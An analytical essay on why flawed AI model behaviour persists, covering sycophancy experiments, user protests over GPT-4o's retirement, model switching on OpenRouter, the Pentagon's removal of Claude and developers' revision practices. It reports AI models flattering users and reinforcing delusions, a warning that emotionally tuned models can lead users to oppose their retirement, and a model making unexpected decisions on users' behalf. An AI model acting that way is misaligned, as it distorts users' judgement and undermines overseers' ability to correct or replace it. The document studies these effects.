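In two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic answers about personal conflicts with answers that told participants they were in the wrong. Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model 6 to 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again for similar questions. The sycophantic answers also made people more certain they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. A fuller version in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), with three experiments and 2,405 participants, also found that people trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

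The comparison exaggerates the appeal of sycophancy, though. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed the other model to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would prefer a flatterer to such a critic, but might prefer a fair-minded adviser to both.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave 500 participants a fairer choice. The participants had short conversations with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, without being told which was which, and then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more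 likely to say its advice was the most objective.

The same researchers also ran a three-week study in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of these AIs or had no AI. The group with the sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This difference was small, at a fifth of a standard deviation, and the sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people. Their preference for advice from friends and family over advice from the AI also shrank by 0.37 points. The AI kept no memory of earlier conversations, so a product with memory might have a stronger effect.

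But people may not want more sycophancy than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 participants make decisions about investments, gifts to strangers, public policy and other matters, some of them after talking to an AI. The ordinary version of the AI was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported what the participant was already inclined to do. When extra instructions raised this gap to 59 points, participants found the AI less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less keen to use it again, though the evidence for that was weaker.

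This study also gives a reason to doubt that ordinary sycophancy does much harm. Talking to the ordinary version moved people's decisions away from their initial inclination by 0.22 standard deviations on average, probably because it told them things they hadn't considered. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had predicted the opposite. However, most of these decisions were much less personal than the conflicts in the other experiments, and they did not involve people in the middle of a delusion.

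Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, and two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees. In one study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version, and in another, 198 people each used one version to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate version as significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between the versions, so the ratings did not reflect how much the AI had helped.

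These results suggest that the models on sale are about as sycophantic as their users want. A developer would gain little by making them more sycophantic, and reducing their sycophancy could lower ratings even from users with no attachment to an old version. This weakens the case that sycophancy persists because of dependence, since a new company with no customers would have much the same reason to build an agreeable model.

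### What OpenAI conceded

OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company changed the models' personality, improved their help with creative ideas, and let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is or choose a style such as Friendly. OpenAI had already promised a choice of several default personalities after the April 2025 rollback, saying that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users.

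A model could be warm without being sycophantic, for example by being kind while telling someone they are wrong. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the answers separately from the verdict on whether the user was right. A friendlier tone did not affect how right participants thought they themselves were. OpenAI could therefore have restored much of what users missed without the sycophancy that distorts their judgement.

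This might not satisfy everyone. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their three AIs the same instructions on tone, and most people still chose the one that agreed with them. Users also have trouble recognising sycophancy. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 7 per cent of people who used the sycophantic AI called it objective or unbiased in their written comments, almost the same as the 8 per cent for the other AI. Someone who mistakes flattery for impartial advice will see no reason to change the setting.

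Training an optional personality can also affect people who never choose it, as when ChatGPT's Nerdy setting led to mentions of goblins outside that setting. Training for a friendlier setting could likewise make the default more agreeable, although OpenAI has not reported that this happened.

### How sycophantic the later models are

GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o when Kirgis and colleagues compared them on the ChatGPT website. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user with conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscientific ideas, and research assistants copied the messages back and forth for 20 turns. They rated each ChatGPT answer for harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing. GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, but GPT-5 still flattered the user and rarely disagreed.

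The size of the difference is uncertain, because there were only 14 conversations with each model on the website and the two raters agreed only moderately. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, even though OpenAI offers that API version for testing how ChatGPT behaves. When the researchers tested the same API name again two months later, they found "a complete reversal in behavior".

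*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) disputes the common complaint that the newer models had lost their empathy. It also mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If that is right, users' attachment could protect a flawed model even when its replacement is just as empathetic.

Sycophancy has continued in later models. On one set of questions, Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the user's stated view 71.7 per cent of the time without special instructions and 54.8 per cent when told to put accuracy first. When a simulated user kept challenging its answers to factual questions, the same instruction raised its accuracy from 59.6 to 81.9 per cent, so the model could resist pressure much better than it did by default.

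*FIGS* (2026) tested eight more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on 390 conversations designed to elicit sycophancy. The rate of sycophantic answers ranged from 26.2 per cent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight models gave such answers about half the time or more.

Telling the models to prioritise accuracy made them colder. In another 110 conversations, where the user deserved some support, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to give it 0.9 per cent of the time without the instruction and 25.5 per cent of the time with it. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9 to 15.5 per cent. A developer that tries to remove sycophancy with a simple instruction may therefore provoke the same complaints of coldness that GPT-5 did.

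These tests used different questions and scoring, so their percentages can't show whether OpenAI's models became more or less sycophantic after GPT-5. The evidence suggests that OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy without eliminating it, and made some of its warmth an optional setting.

The remaining sycophancy probably has little to do with GPT-4o's users. Other companies' models are also sycophantic, although those companies faced no such protest. Conlon and Schwardmann sent standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time. A shared cause, such as training on ratings from people who like agreement, explains this better than one company's fear of upsetting its existing users.

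### Quieter retirements

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, but its announcement gave a special explanation only for GPT-4o. OpenAI more quietly retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, GPT-4.5 in June and some of ChatGPT's voice modes in November.

Some users probably disliked these changes too. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which collected Japanese and English reactions to the switch to GPT-5, includes expressions of grief but also complaints about weaker reasoning and uneven performance. People with practical complaints may adapt or move to another product, so a retirement that draws little protest can still leave them worse off.

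Users also had an unusually long time to become attached to GPT-4o. It had been ChatGPT's default model for nearly 15 months before OpenAI first removed it, whereas OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT about four months after its release. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 Replika users in which relationships with the chatbot generally developed gradually. If attachment to general-purpose models also grows gradually, replacing them every few months would give users less time to become attached to each one. Their attachment might instead shift to what stays the same between versions, such as ChatGPT's memory of past conversations or a familiar personality setting. OpenAI could then retire models without much protest but find it harder to change the personality that users expect each new model to have.

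## How often customers switch models, and what a forced switch cost

OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite users' protests, partly because few people still chose it. There is a fuller record of which models businesses call from their own software, because they pay by the token and one large marketplace publishes token totals. These customers took up new models very quickly in 2025 and 2026, but it is harder to tell how many left an old supplier to do so.

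### Turnover on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace that connects customers to hundreds of models through a single API. Customers name a model in each request and can list others as fallbacks. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) analyses the usage figures that OpenRouter publishes for each model, covering January to December 2025.

In December, the ten most popular models handled about 60 per cent of all tokens. They had handled about 30 per cent in September, and none of them was on the market in February. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the leaders early in the year, had almost disappeared by December. The leading companies changed as well. Anthropic peaked at 50 per cent of tokens early in the year, Google reached just over 40 per cent by mid-year, and in late August xAI took a large share from both with a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1. Demirer,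 Fradkin and Tadelis describe the same frequent turnover in a 2026 version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

These figures probably overstate how readily the average business switches. OpenRouter mostly attracts app developers, many of them at start-ups, and it is designed to make switching models easy. Programming accounts for nearly half of its traffic. A bank that spent a year getting one supplier's model through its security checks would probably buy directly from that supplier or a cloud host, so it would not appear in the data.

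A company can also lose market share without losing customers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* estimates OpenRouter's traffic in three separate weeks. It separately counts the closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US companies (trillion tokens) | Their share |
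|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

In the first half of 2026 the four companies' share fell by almost two thirds, even though customers sent them nearly three times as many tokens. Their share fell because total usage grew enormously and they won only 17 per cent of the increase. Some customers left. The same paper mentions Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But the fall in share is poor evidence of how many others did the same, because the market was growing so fast.

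### One main model per firm

OpenRouter's public totals mostly don't show what individual firms do, so Demirer and colleagues used records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, covering July 2023 to June 2025. Over that period, the share of firms using only one model in a given month fell from more than 75 per cent to slightly more than half. Most of the firms that used several models still sent over 90 per cent of their tokens to one of them, although a substantial share sent at least 15 per cent to a second. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms were trying out the other models rather than using each for a different task.

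Firms that concentrate their use on one model may still switch to another. A firm that sends everything to one model in March and everything to its successor in June will look equally concentrated in both months. If it tests the successor in April and May, it will temporarily look like a firm that uses two models. The Azure figures are therefore consistent with the rapid turnover on OpenRouter.

They also miss any use of models outside Azure. During those two years, the only widely used models on Azure were OpenAI's, so a firm that ran half its work on Claude through Amazon would count as using one model. The 2026 version uses only OpenRouter data, and its abstract does not repeat the finding.

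Even so, if a firm sends 90 per cent of its work to one model, a change in that model will affect almost all of that work at once. The firm's experiments with other models give it some idea of which one it could switch to, but it would still have to rewrite its prompts.

Usage looks less concentrated on one model within apps than within firms. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model in the coding apps Cline and Roo Code, with Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. Users of both apps also relied substantially on DeepSeek, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an early version of GPT-4.1. Two chat apps, SillyTavern and Shapes Inc, each had a different mixture of models. This doesn't contradict the Azure data, because an app's mixture may come from thousands of users who each have one favourite. But the app's builder has to make the software work with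 several models' habits, so the builder is less exposed to a change in any one of them.

### Upgrading within a family

Fradkin also looked at how the use of existing models changed when a new one arrived, using daily OpenRouter figures from 11 January to 11 April 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. As customers adopted it, their use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while their use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B showed no obvious change. Customers also adopted Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro within weeks, but their use of comparable models did not visibly fall.

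Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined even though OpenRouter's total traffic grew about fivefold in those three months, so many of its customers must have moved, and the timing suggests they moved to its successor. The flat lines for the other models are weaker evidence, because DeepSeek might have lost customers to Claude and replaced them with newcomers. Fradkin also has to assume that no other important event, such as a big app joining OpenRouter, happened at the same time.

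Demirer and colleagues, whose study supersedes Fradkin's, found the same pattern with later Sonnet models. In programming, the most popular model changed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, immediately after each release. Customers with other uses switched more slowly, and those who used models for trivia or marketing had still not moved to the latest version of Gemini.

A few customers hardly upgrade at all. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from the year to November 2025. Some of it still went to GPT-4, a model from 2023 that cost about $34 per million tokens, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $2. GPT-4 scored about a third as high as the best models of late 2025 on the benchmark index that Demirer and colleagues use, which makes it hard to believe Aubakirova and colleagues' suggestion that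 customers reserved it for the most demanding tasks. Customers could also get a model of the same class for about a thousandth of GPT-4's original price.

Software that nobody had got round to updating seems a more likely explanation. If so, GPT-4's usage is the clearest sign in the market data of customers stuck on an old version. But that usage was only about one two-thousandth of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so very little of OpenRouter's traffic came from customers stuck for this reason.

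### Early users who stay

Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, think some customers do become locked in. They grouped users by the month in which they first used a model, then counted how many used it again in each later month. Most groups left quickly. But about 40 per cent of those who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still using it in the fifth month, as were about 40 per cent of those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. With GPT-4o mini, the July 2024 group stayed for a long time and every later group left.

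They explain this by what they call the "Glass Slipper" effect, after Cinderella. Some customers have a problem that no existing model can solve, so they try each new model on it. When one works, they build their systems around it and have little reason to switch again. Customers who don't find a fit keep trying new models. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, for example, never kept a loyal group of customers.

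The data can't show whether this is the reason. Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to what users asked or what the models answered. They also counted anyone who came back in a given month, however many requests they made. People who try a model in its first weeks may simply be heavier users who would still be active five months later with almost any model.

If customers stayed mainly because they had gradually built things such as prompts and tests around a model, later groups should have become attached too, since they had the same opportunity. Most didn't, which suggests that the users in the launch groups were unusual or had unusual needs. However, later groups had less time before a better model came out. Even in the two loyal groups, about 60 per cent of users had stopped using the model by the fifth month.

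Some users of DeepSeek's models left and later returned. For example, activity among people who first used DeepSeek R1 in April 2025 rose again around the third month. Aubakirova and colleagues suspect that these users had tried the alternatives and found them worse. If so, leaving and returning were fairly easy for them, and a developer that drives such customers away may still win them back.

### What customers pay extra for

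*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* lists several things a departing customer has to replace, including chat history, the permissions and settings of coding agents, and credentials for MCP connections. It infers that these matter from how much customers pay to stay with closed models, but does not put a price on any of them.

The paper cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025, which found that closed models handled about 80 per cent of tokens even though open models reached about 90 per cent of their performance for much less money. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. The paper gives the price difference as around six times, but these figures make it about eight. The study estimated that moving more work to open models could save the world economy about $25 billion a year.

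According to the paper, customers pay this premium for reliability, integration and "the avoidance of migration costs". Only the last is clearly a switching cost. A new customer with no software to migrate would still pay more for a more reliable model.

Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap, with open models 87 per cent cheaper than closed ones with the same benchmark score. They do not attribute the gap to switching costs. They suggest that benchmarks may miss important differences in quality, or that customers value open models less because of weaker brands, privacy concerns or less support. Small differences in quality can add up when a task takes many steps, as in Tursio's product.

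Fradkin noticed the same puzzle among closed models. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 per cent on a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 per cent, yet programmers kept using Claude. Fradkin suggests that Claude might have had better "vibes" for coding, a stronger brand or closer integration with particular tools. Liking Claude's "vibes" could mean liking its default character. A customer who stays because they like how a model behaves is not locked in, although they might leave if the developer changed that behaviour.

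Comparing new customers with existing ones, as Handel did with new recruits and existing employees, could help here. If new customers chose open models much more often than existing customers with the same kind of work, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the switching cost. But OpenRouter's public totals don't separate the two groups.

Estimates of open models' share of OpenRouter's traffic also differ. The study behind the $25 billion figure implies about 20 per cent between May and September 2025, whereas Demirer and colleagues found that the share rose to 45 per cent by August.

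Customers can be slow to switch hosts even when the model stays the same. Several companies may host the same open model at very different prices, and a customer can usually change host without rewriting any prompts. Demirer and colleagues estimated that if a host cut its price by 10 per cent, its usage would rise by only slightly more than 10 per cent. Some hosts are faster or more reliable, which explains part of this, and the estimate covers only the short run. But since customers respond this weakly even when the model's behaviour would stay the same, reliance on that behaviour can't explain all of their reluctance to change models.

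A new supplier's model also behaves differently, which can reduce the savings from switching. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 at roughly half the token price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Running a standard set of benchmarks on it cost only 29 per cent less, partly because Kimi K3 is wordy. It produced about 130 million output tokens, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. Moonshot also acknowledged that Kimi K3 can be too proactive when a request is ambiguous and make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. A firm moving from a more cautious model might have to write new rules to prevent that.

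### A new version or a new supplier

Anthropic keeps a customer's revenue when they move from one Claude model to the next, but loses it when they move to Gemini. Much of the customer's work is the same either way, because someone has to test the prompts and fix whatever fails. But a customer who stays with Anthropic can usually keep their contract, security approval and billing, and most of their code for sending requests.

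If customers readily take up a developer's new versions, behavioural lock-in is weak, and the developer can expect them to put up with some change in behaviour when it corrects a flawed disposition. A change they dislike is riskier for the developer when vendor lock-in is weak, because they will readily leave for rivals. The OpenRouter data contain signs of both kinds of movement.

The quick move from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 is encouraging for a developer in this position. Customers accepted a model with different habits within weeks, with no visible rush to competitors. But they got something in return, because Anthropic had promoted the new model's strengths in coding and web development. They could also keep using the old version if their prompts worked badly with the new one, as some users of Cline and Roo Code apparently did.

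A correction that customers don't want might go less smoothly. In the earlier property valuation example, adapting to a less sycophantic model would have cost each firm more than it gained. A developer could give customers a reason to adapt by releasing the correction together with a gain in capability, which is easier when releases are frequent. But when the two are combined, a customer who gets worse results won't know whether the correction or something else in the new version caused them.

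Growth also weakens the case for keeping a flaw. Customers of the four big US companies sent about three times as many tokens through OpenRouter in July 2026 as in January. If a developer had kept a flaw to spare its January customers some work, the usage added by July, nearly twice January's total, would have been exposed to it too. Some of that growth came from existing customers doing more, so the number of new customers is uncertain. Still, the longer a developer waits to fix a flaw, the more software will probably rely on it. When growth slows, existing customers will matter more to the developer, and it may become more cautious about fixing flaws.

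Customers may also be unable to leave all at once after an unpopular change, because rivals may lack the computing capacity to serve them. After Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions for a time because demand exceeded its capacity.

### The order to remove Claude

Customers on OpenRouter choose when to switch models, but in early 2026 the leadership of the US Department of Defense ordered it to abandon Claude, although the model was already part of the department's classified systems.

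Palantir, a defence technology company, hosted Claude inside secure military networks. Armed forces use its Maven Smart System for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to a Reuters report cited in ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, later said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company made it.

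The dispute was over what the military could do with Claude. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon wanted four AI companies to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not permit the mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A senior official complained that it was unclear what these categories covered, and that the Pentagon could not work with a supplier if it had to negotiate individual uses or have Claude "unexpectedly block certain applications".

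That complaint covers both contract terms and the model's behaviour. A model may refuse to do something its contract permits, or readily do something the contract forbids. Dropping the two limits from the contract would not by itself have changed Claude's refusals.

The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within six months, by the end of August. On 5 March it formally told Anthropic that the company and its products were a supply-chain risk, "effective immediately". Toropin called the designation unprecedented and noted that it could force other government contractors to stop using Claude (*Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic went to court, but a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

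### Forecasts and outcome

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". The magazine expected the harder part would come afterwards, when people had to rewire everything they had built around Claude.

In March, forecasts for the whole process were much longer than the six months in the order. By one forecast, recertifying systems with a new model would take 12 to 18 months. Staff would also have to rebuild their workflows, and some were putting off the change. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (17 March 2026) reports that the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, thought the military needed over a month before it could begin to give up the Anthropic tools it was using in its Iran operations.

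*The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in June, more than three months after the order, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. The work then seems to have gone quickly. On 10 September, Michael estimated that "about 90% has transitioned" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of September.

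On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a summary of that report for the Korean outlet iNews24, says the Pentagon missed its August target because Claude was in several systems. It puts the delay at about two months, although the two dates are only five weeks apart.

This explanation is also hard to reconcile with Michael's account. 정 lists Maven among the places where the Pentagon used Claude, but Michael had said Maven moved long before the deadline. Both could be right if other systems caused the delay, but neither names those systems.

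Still, the removal took a little over seven months, compared with the 12 to 18 months forecast for recertification alone. The Pentagon may have sped up its approvals or postponed some, in which case the forecast could have been accurate for the normal procedure. Michael's figure of 90 per cent is also hard to interpret, because it could refer to systems, users or workload, and the last tenth may have been the most difficult. As the official in charge of the Pentagon's technology, Michael had an interest in presenting the transition as a success.

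The outcome suggests that forecasts of how hard a switch will be should be treated with caution. People asked how long a change will take know in detail what they would have to redo, but may not know which steps their superiors will waive. Staff who want to keep a system also have a reason to give a high estimate. A developer that asked customers how much trouble a change in a model's behaviour would cause could get inflated answers for the same reasons.

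### A removal that nobody had to justify

The Pentagon's leaders did not need to show that switching was worth the disruption. A firm in their position would have weighed the disruption against the expected gains, and might well have stayed. The case therefore shows roughly how fast a large organisation can leave a supplier when forced to, but not how much disruption would deter a customer that is free to stay.

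The military had also not built the kind of dependence on Claude that is hardest to undo. According to Scientific American, Claude can carry out complex, multi-step tasks on its own, but the Pentagon did not use it that way. Staff used it much like a chatbot, and in Maven it helped to sort and analyse information. If Claude had been running hundreds of agents with their own tools and permissions, the Pentagon would have had to replace far more than prompts. It would also have had to resend the agents' histories to new models, though this would have been a smaller burden.

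A figure like Michael's 90 per cent would leave out some of the costs. People who check a model's work learn where it tends to go wrong. An analyst might know that a model often confuses similar place names but rarely gets a date wrong, and so would check the names more carefully. That analyst could miss more errors from a replacement with the opposite weakness, even if it made fewer errors overall. Operators who had worked with Claude had to unlearn its typical errors and learn those of another model. Using several models protects the Pentagon against trouble with one supplier, but it gives operators more kinds of error to learn.

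Reports of what users thought of the change are too limited to show whether they lost anything. Michael said that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. One anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems.

But that official blamed the government's GenAI.mil platform, which had no API access and did not let people build agents or connect it to their inboxes. The platform handles unclassified work and at first offered only Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the arrival of two more models on 31 August. The comparison therefore reflects the software around the models more than the loss of Claude from classified systems.

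The case is also a poor example of behavioural lock-in, because Anthropic kept its limits out of objection to the uses they ruled out, not to protect customers who relied on them. The Pentagon wanted the limits removed, and Anthropic lost it as a customer. The Pentagon depended heavily on Claude, but this neither led it to keep the contract nor led Anthropic to remove the limits.

### Withdrawn after three days

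Another government order, in June 2026, affected Claude Fable 5 before customers could build much on it. On 12 June, three days after launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

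Even with a good set of tests, Tursio needs a couple of weeks to move its product to a new model. A firm working at that speed would hardly have begun moving to Fable 5 by the third day, and its software would still have been running on its previous model. Losing Fable 5 would have interrupted the firm's plans, but the firm would not have had to repair anything.

A year later, the same order could have been much more disruptive. Firms would have rewritten their prompts for Fable 5 and learned how it behaves. They might also have had no old version to go back to, because Anthropic normally guarantees access to a model for only about a year after release.

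## Keeping behaviour open to change, and when resistance to change is useful

A developer can change a model's behaviour most easily before anyone has built on it, but usually finds the flaws afterwards. How hard they are to correct then depends partly on what the developer did in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already rewrite their behaviour specifications fairly freely, but this is only a start, because customers build on the models and hardly at all on the specifications.

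### How far the written rules have changed

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024 and a much fuller one in February 2025. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it meant the new version to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. The new version also loosened some refusals. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that the models had previously avoided controversial topics, and that OpenAI now held that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda".

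On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its whole Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it also adjusted some defaults, retired much of the detailed style guidance, and added a section on how a model should use past conversations and memories to work out what someone wants.

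OpenAI's update to its Model Spec changed the layout more than the substance. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. The red lines did not change, and the chain of command stayed essentially the same. Controlling and communicating the side effects of an action used to be a root-level requirement, which only OpenAI can change, but users can now override it. OpenAI also cut sections that asked the model to love humanity and be curious. It counted these as style, which Mowshowitz thinks was a mistake.

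Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026, partly because Claude had trouble applying the old instructions to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes a move away from a simple list of rules. The new text explains at length what Anthropic wants and why. Forethought predicts that switching between a rule-based and a character-based specification would be difficult. Anthropic has now made such a switch, though only 32 months after publishing its first constitution.

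There is little sign that either company delayed or softened a revision to protect those who depend on its models. The reasons they gave concern the models themselves. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, for example, argues that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. If customers' reliance did hold a developer back, it would probably do so later, when the developer trains its next model and finds out which customers' software stops working.

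### A new document and an old model

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October text and says it is testing new ways to train them on the five values. Anthropic treats *Claude's Constitution* as the final authority on what it wants from Claude, but warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match, and promises to report the differences in its system cards (the reports it issues with each model). Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it, so customers using those models can't infer much from the text.

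Behaviour also changes while the document stays the same. Nobody wrote goblins into the Model Spec.

Counting revisions shows how willing a company is to change its mind, but reveals little about how easily it can change its models. Finding that out would require testing the models before and after each revision to see which intended changes did not appear. OpenAI has done part of this since 2025. Maginative mentions test prompts that AI systems generated and experts reviewed, and a pilot study with more than 1,000 users. The early results showed improvement, but testing whether a model follows the Spec can't distinguish a change that training failed to produce from one that the company held back to avoid upsetting customers.

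The lag has one benefit for people who depend on the models. If the text changes first, they can read it to learn roughly how the behaviour will change.

### Long notice and fixed snapshots

Notice gives customers time to adapt, and a snapshot lets them run the old and new models on the same requests. Once Anthropic announces a model's retirement, it also closes the model to new customers, so the number of customers who depend on it does not grow during the notice period. Existing customers can keep using the model until the retirement date. They can export a record of their use by model and by API key, which should help them find forgotten programs that still call the old version.

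All this keeps the flawed model running. In the valuation example, suppose that six more months of notice would cut each firm's cost of adapting from $3,000 to $2,000. The 10,000 firms would save $10 million, but another half-year of poor valuations would lose lenders and buyers $25 million and deprive the firms of $5 million in benefits from better valuations. For a harmless habit, such as frequent use of bulleted lists, the longer notice would be well worth it.

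A single notice period for every retirement therefore makes little sense. Developers would do better to base the length on whom the model harms, with short notice when it harms outsiders. They may be reluctant to do this, because they would have to say publicly that a model they have been selling harms people.

### Telling customers what changed

A firm that has to migrate must retest its prompts, recalculate its test baselines, rebuild its caches and check every program that reads the model's output. *The model deprecation cliff* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, lists these tasks and adds that spending on computing often rises temporarily by tenfold to a hundredfold. That range probably describes bad cases. The post also observes that the teams that cope well built their tests before the retirement notice arrived. This is easier to believe, and it agrees with Tursio's experience.

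The developer could do some of this work once for all its customers by publishing a list of the dispositions it has changed, sample requests that the old and new models handle differently, and tests that customers can run against their own prompts. Anthropic's migration guide already lists some of these changes. One sample request about painkillers might be enough to reveal the problem to the homework company that unknowingly relied on refusals.

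However, a developer can only announce the changes it has noticed. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests in April 2025 measured sycophancy, so a list of changes based on those tests could not have included it. A detailed list can also help people misuse a model by showing them which requests it has stopped refusing. Customers may also start to treat everything on the list as a promise, which would increase the reliance that the list was supposed to make manageable.

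### Turning a flaw into an option

A developer that wants to drop a disposition some people like can offer it as a setting, as OpenAI did with warmth after GPT-4o. After the October revision, most of OpenAI's rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, so OpenAI could offer many dispositions this way.

Most people never change a default, so making the corrected behaviour the default removes the flaw for nearly everyone. Keeping the old behaviour as an option lets the few who would miss it continue using it. Making the correction optional instead would have almost no effect.

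Settings work well when the person who chooses them bears the consequences. An "agreeable" setting for property valuations would appeal most to firms that gain from high valuations, while lenders would bear the losses. Developers also have to train and test each setting again for every new model, and the Nerdy personality showed that behaviour trained into one option can appear when that option isn't selected.

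### Releasing a change in stages

A developer often doesn't know how many customers a correction would drive away, and may keep the flaw because it fears losing many of them. It can find out by releasing the correction to some customers first.

The valuation developer breaks even if 2 per cent of its customers leave over the fix, and it fears losing 5 per cent. Suppose it gives the new version to 500 of the 10,000 firms, chosen at random, and compares them with firms that kept the old one. About 10 extra firms would leave at the break-even rate and about 25 at the feared rate. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap as wide as the second. The test puts a few firms' revenue at risk, but if it shows that the fear was exaggerated, as the forecasts about removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems seem to have been, the flaw is no longer locked in.

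A trial's result depends on what the developer chooses to measure. OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update passed a small trial because users seemed to like it. A more honest valuation model would fail a trial that measures approval, because users would like it less. The developer would also have to account for the interests of the lenders, who are not in the trial.

### Varying what nobody promised

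Under a scheme called GREASE, browsers send meaningless values to servers so that faulty software fails early. A model developer could likewise vary model habits it has never promised to keep, such as whether a one-word answer ends with a full stop, so that nobody writes a parser that depends on them. The opposite approach is a compatibility adapter, which is trained to make a new model repeat some of the old one's mistakes.

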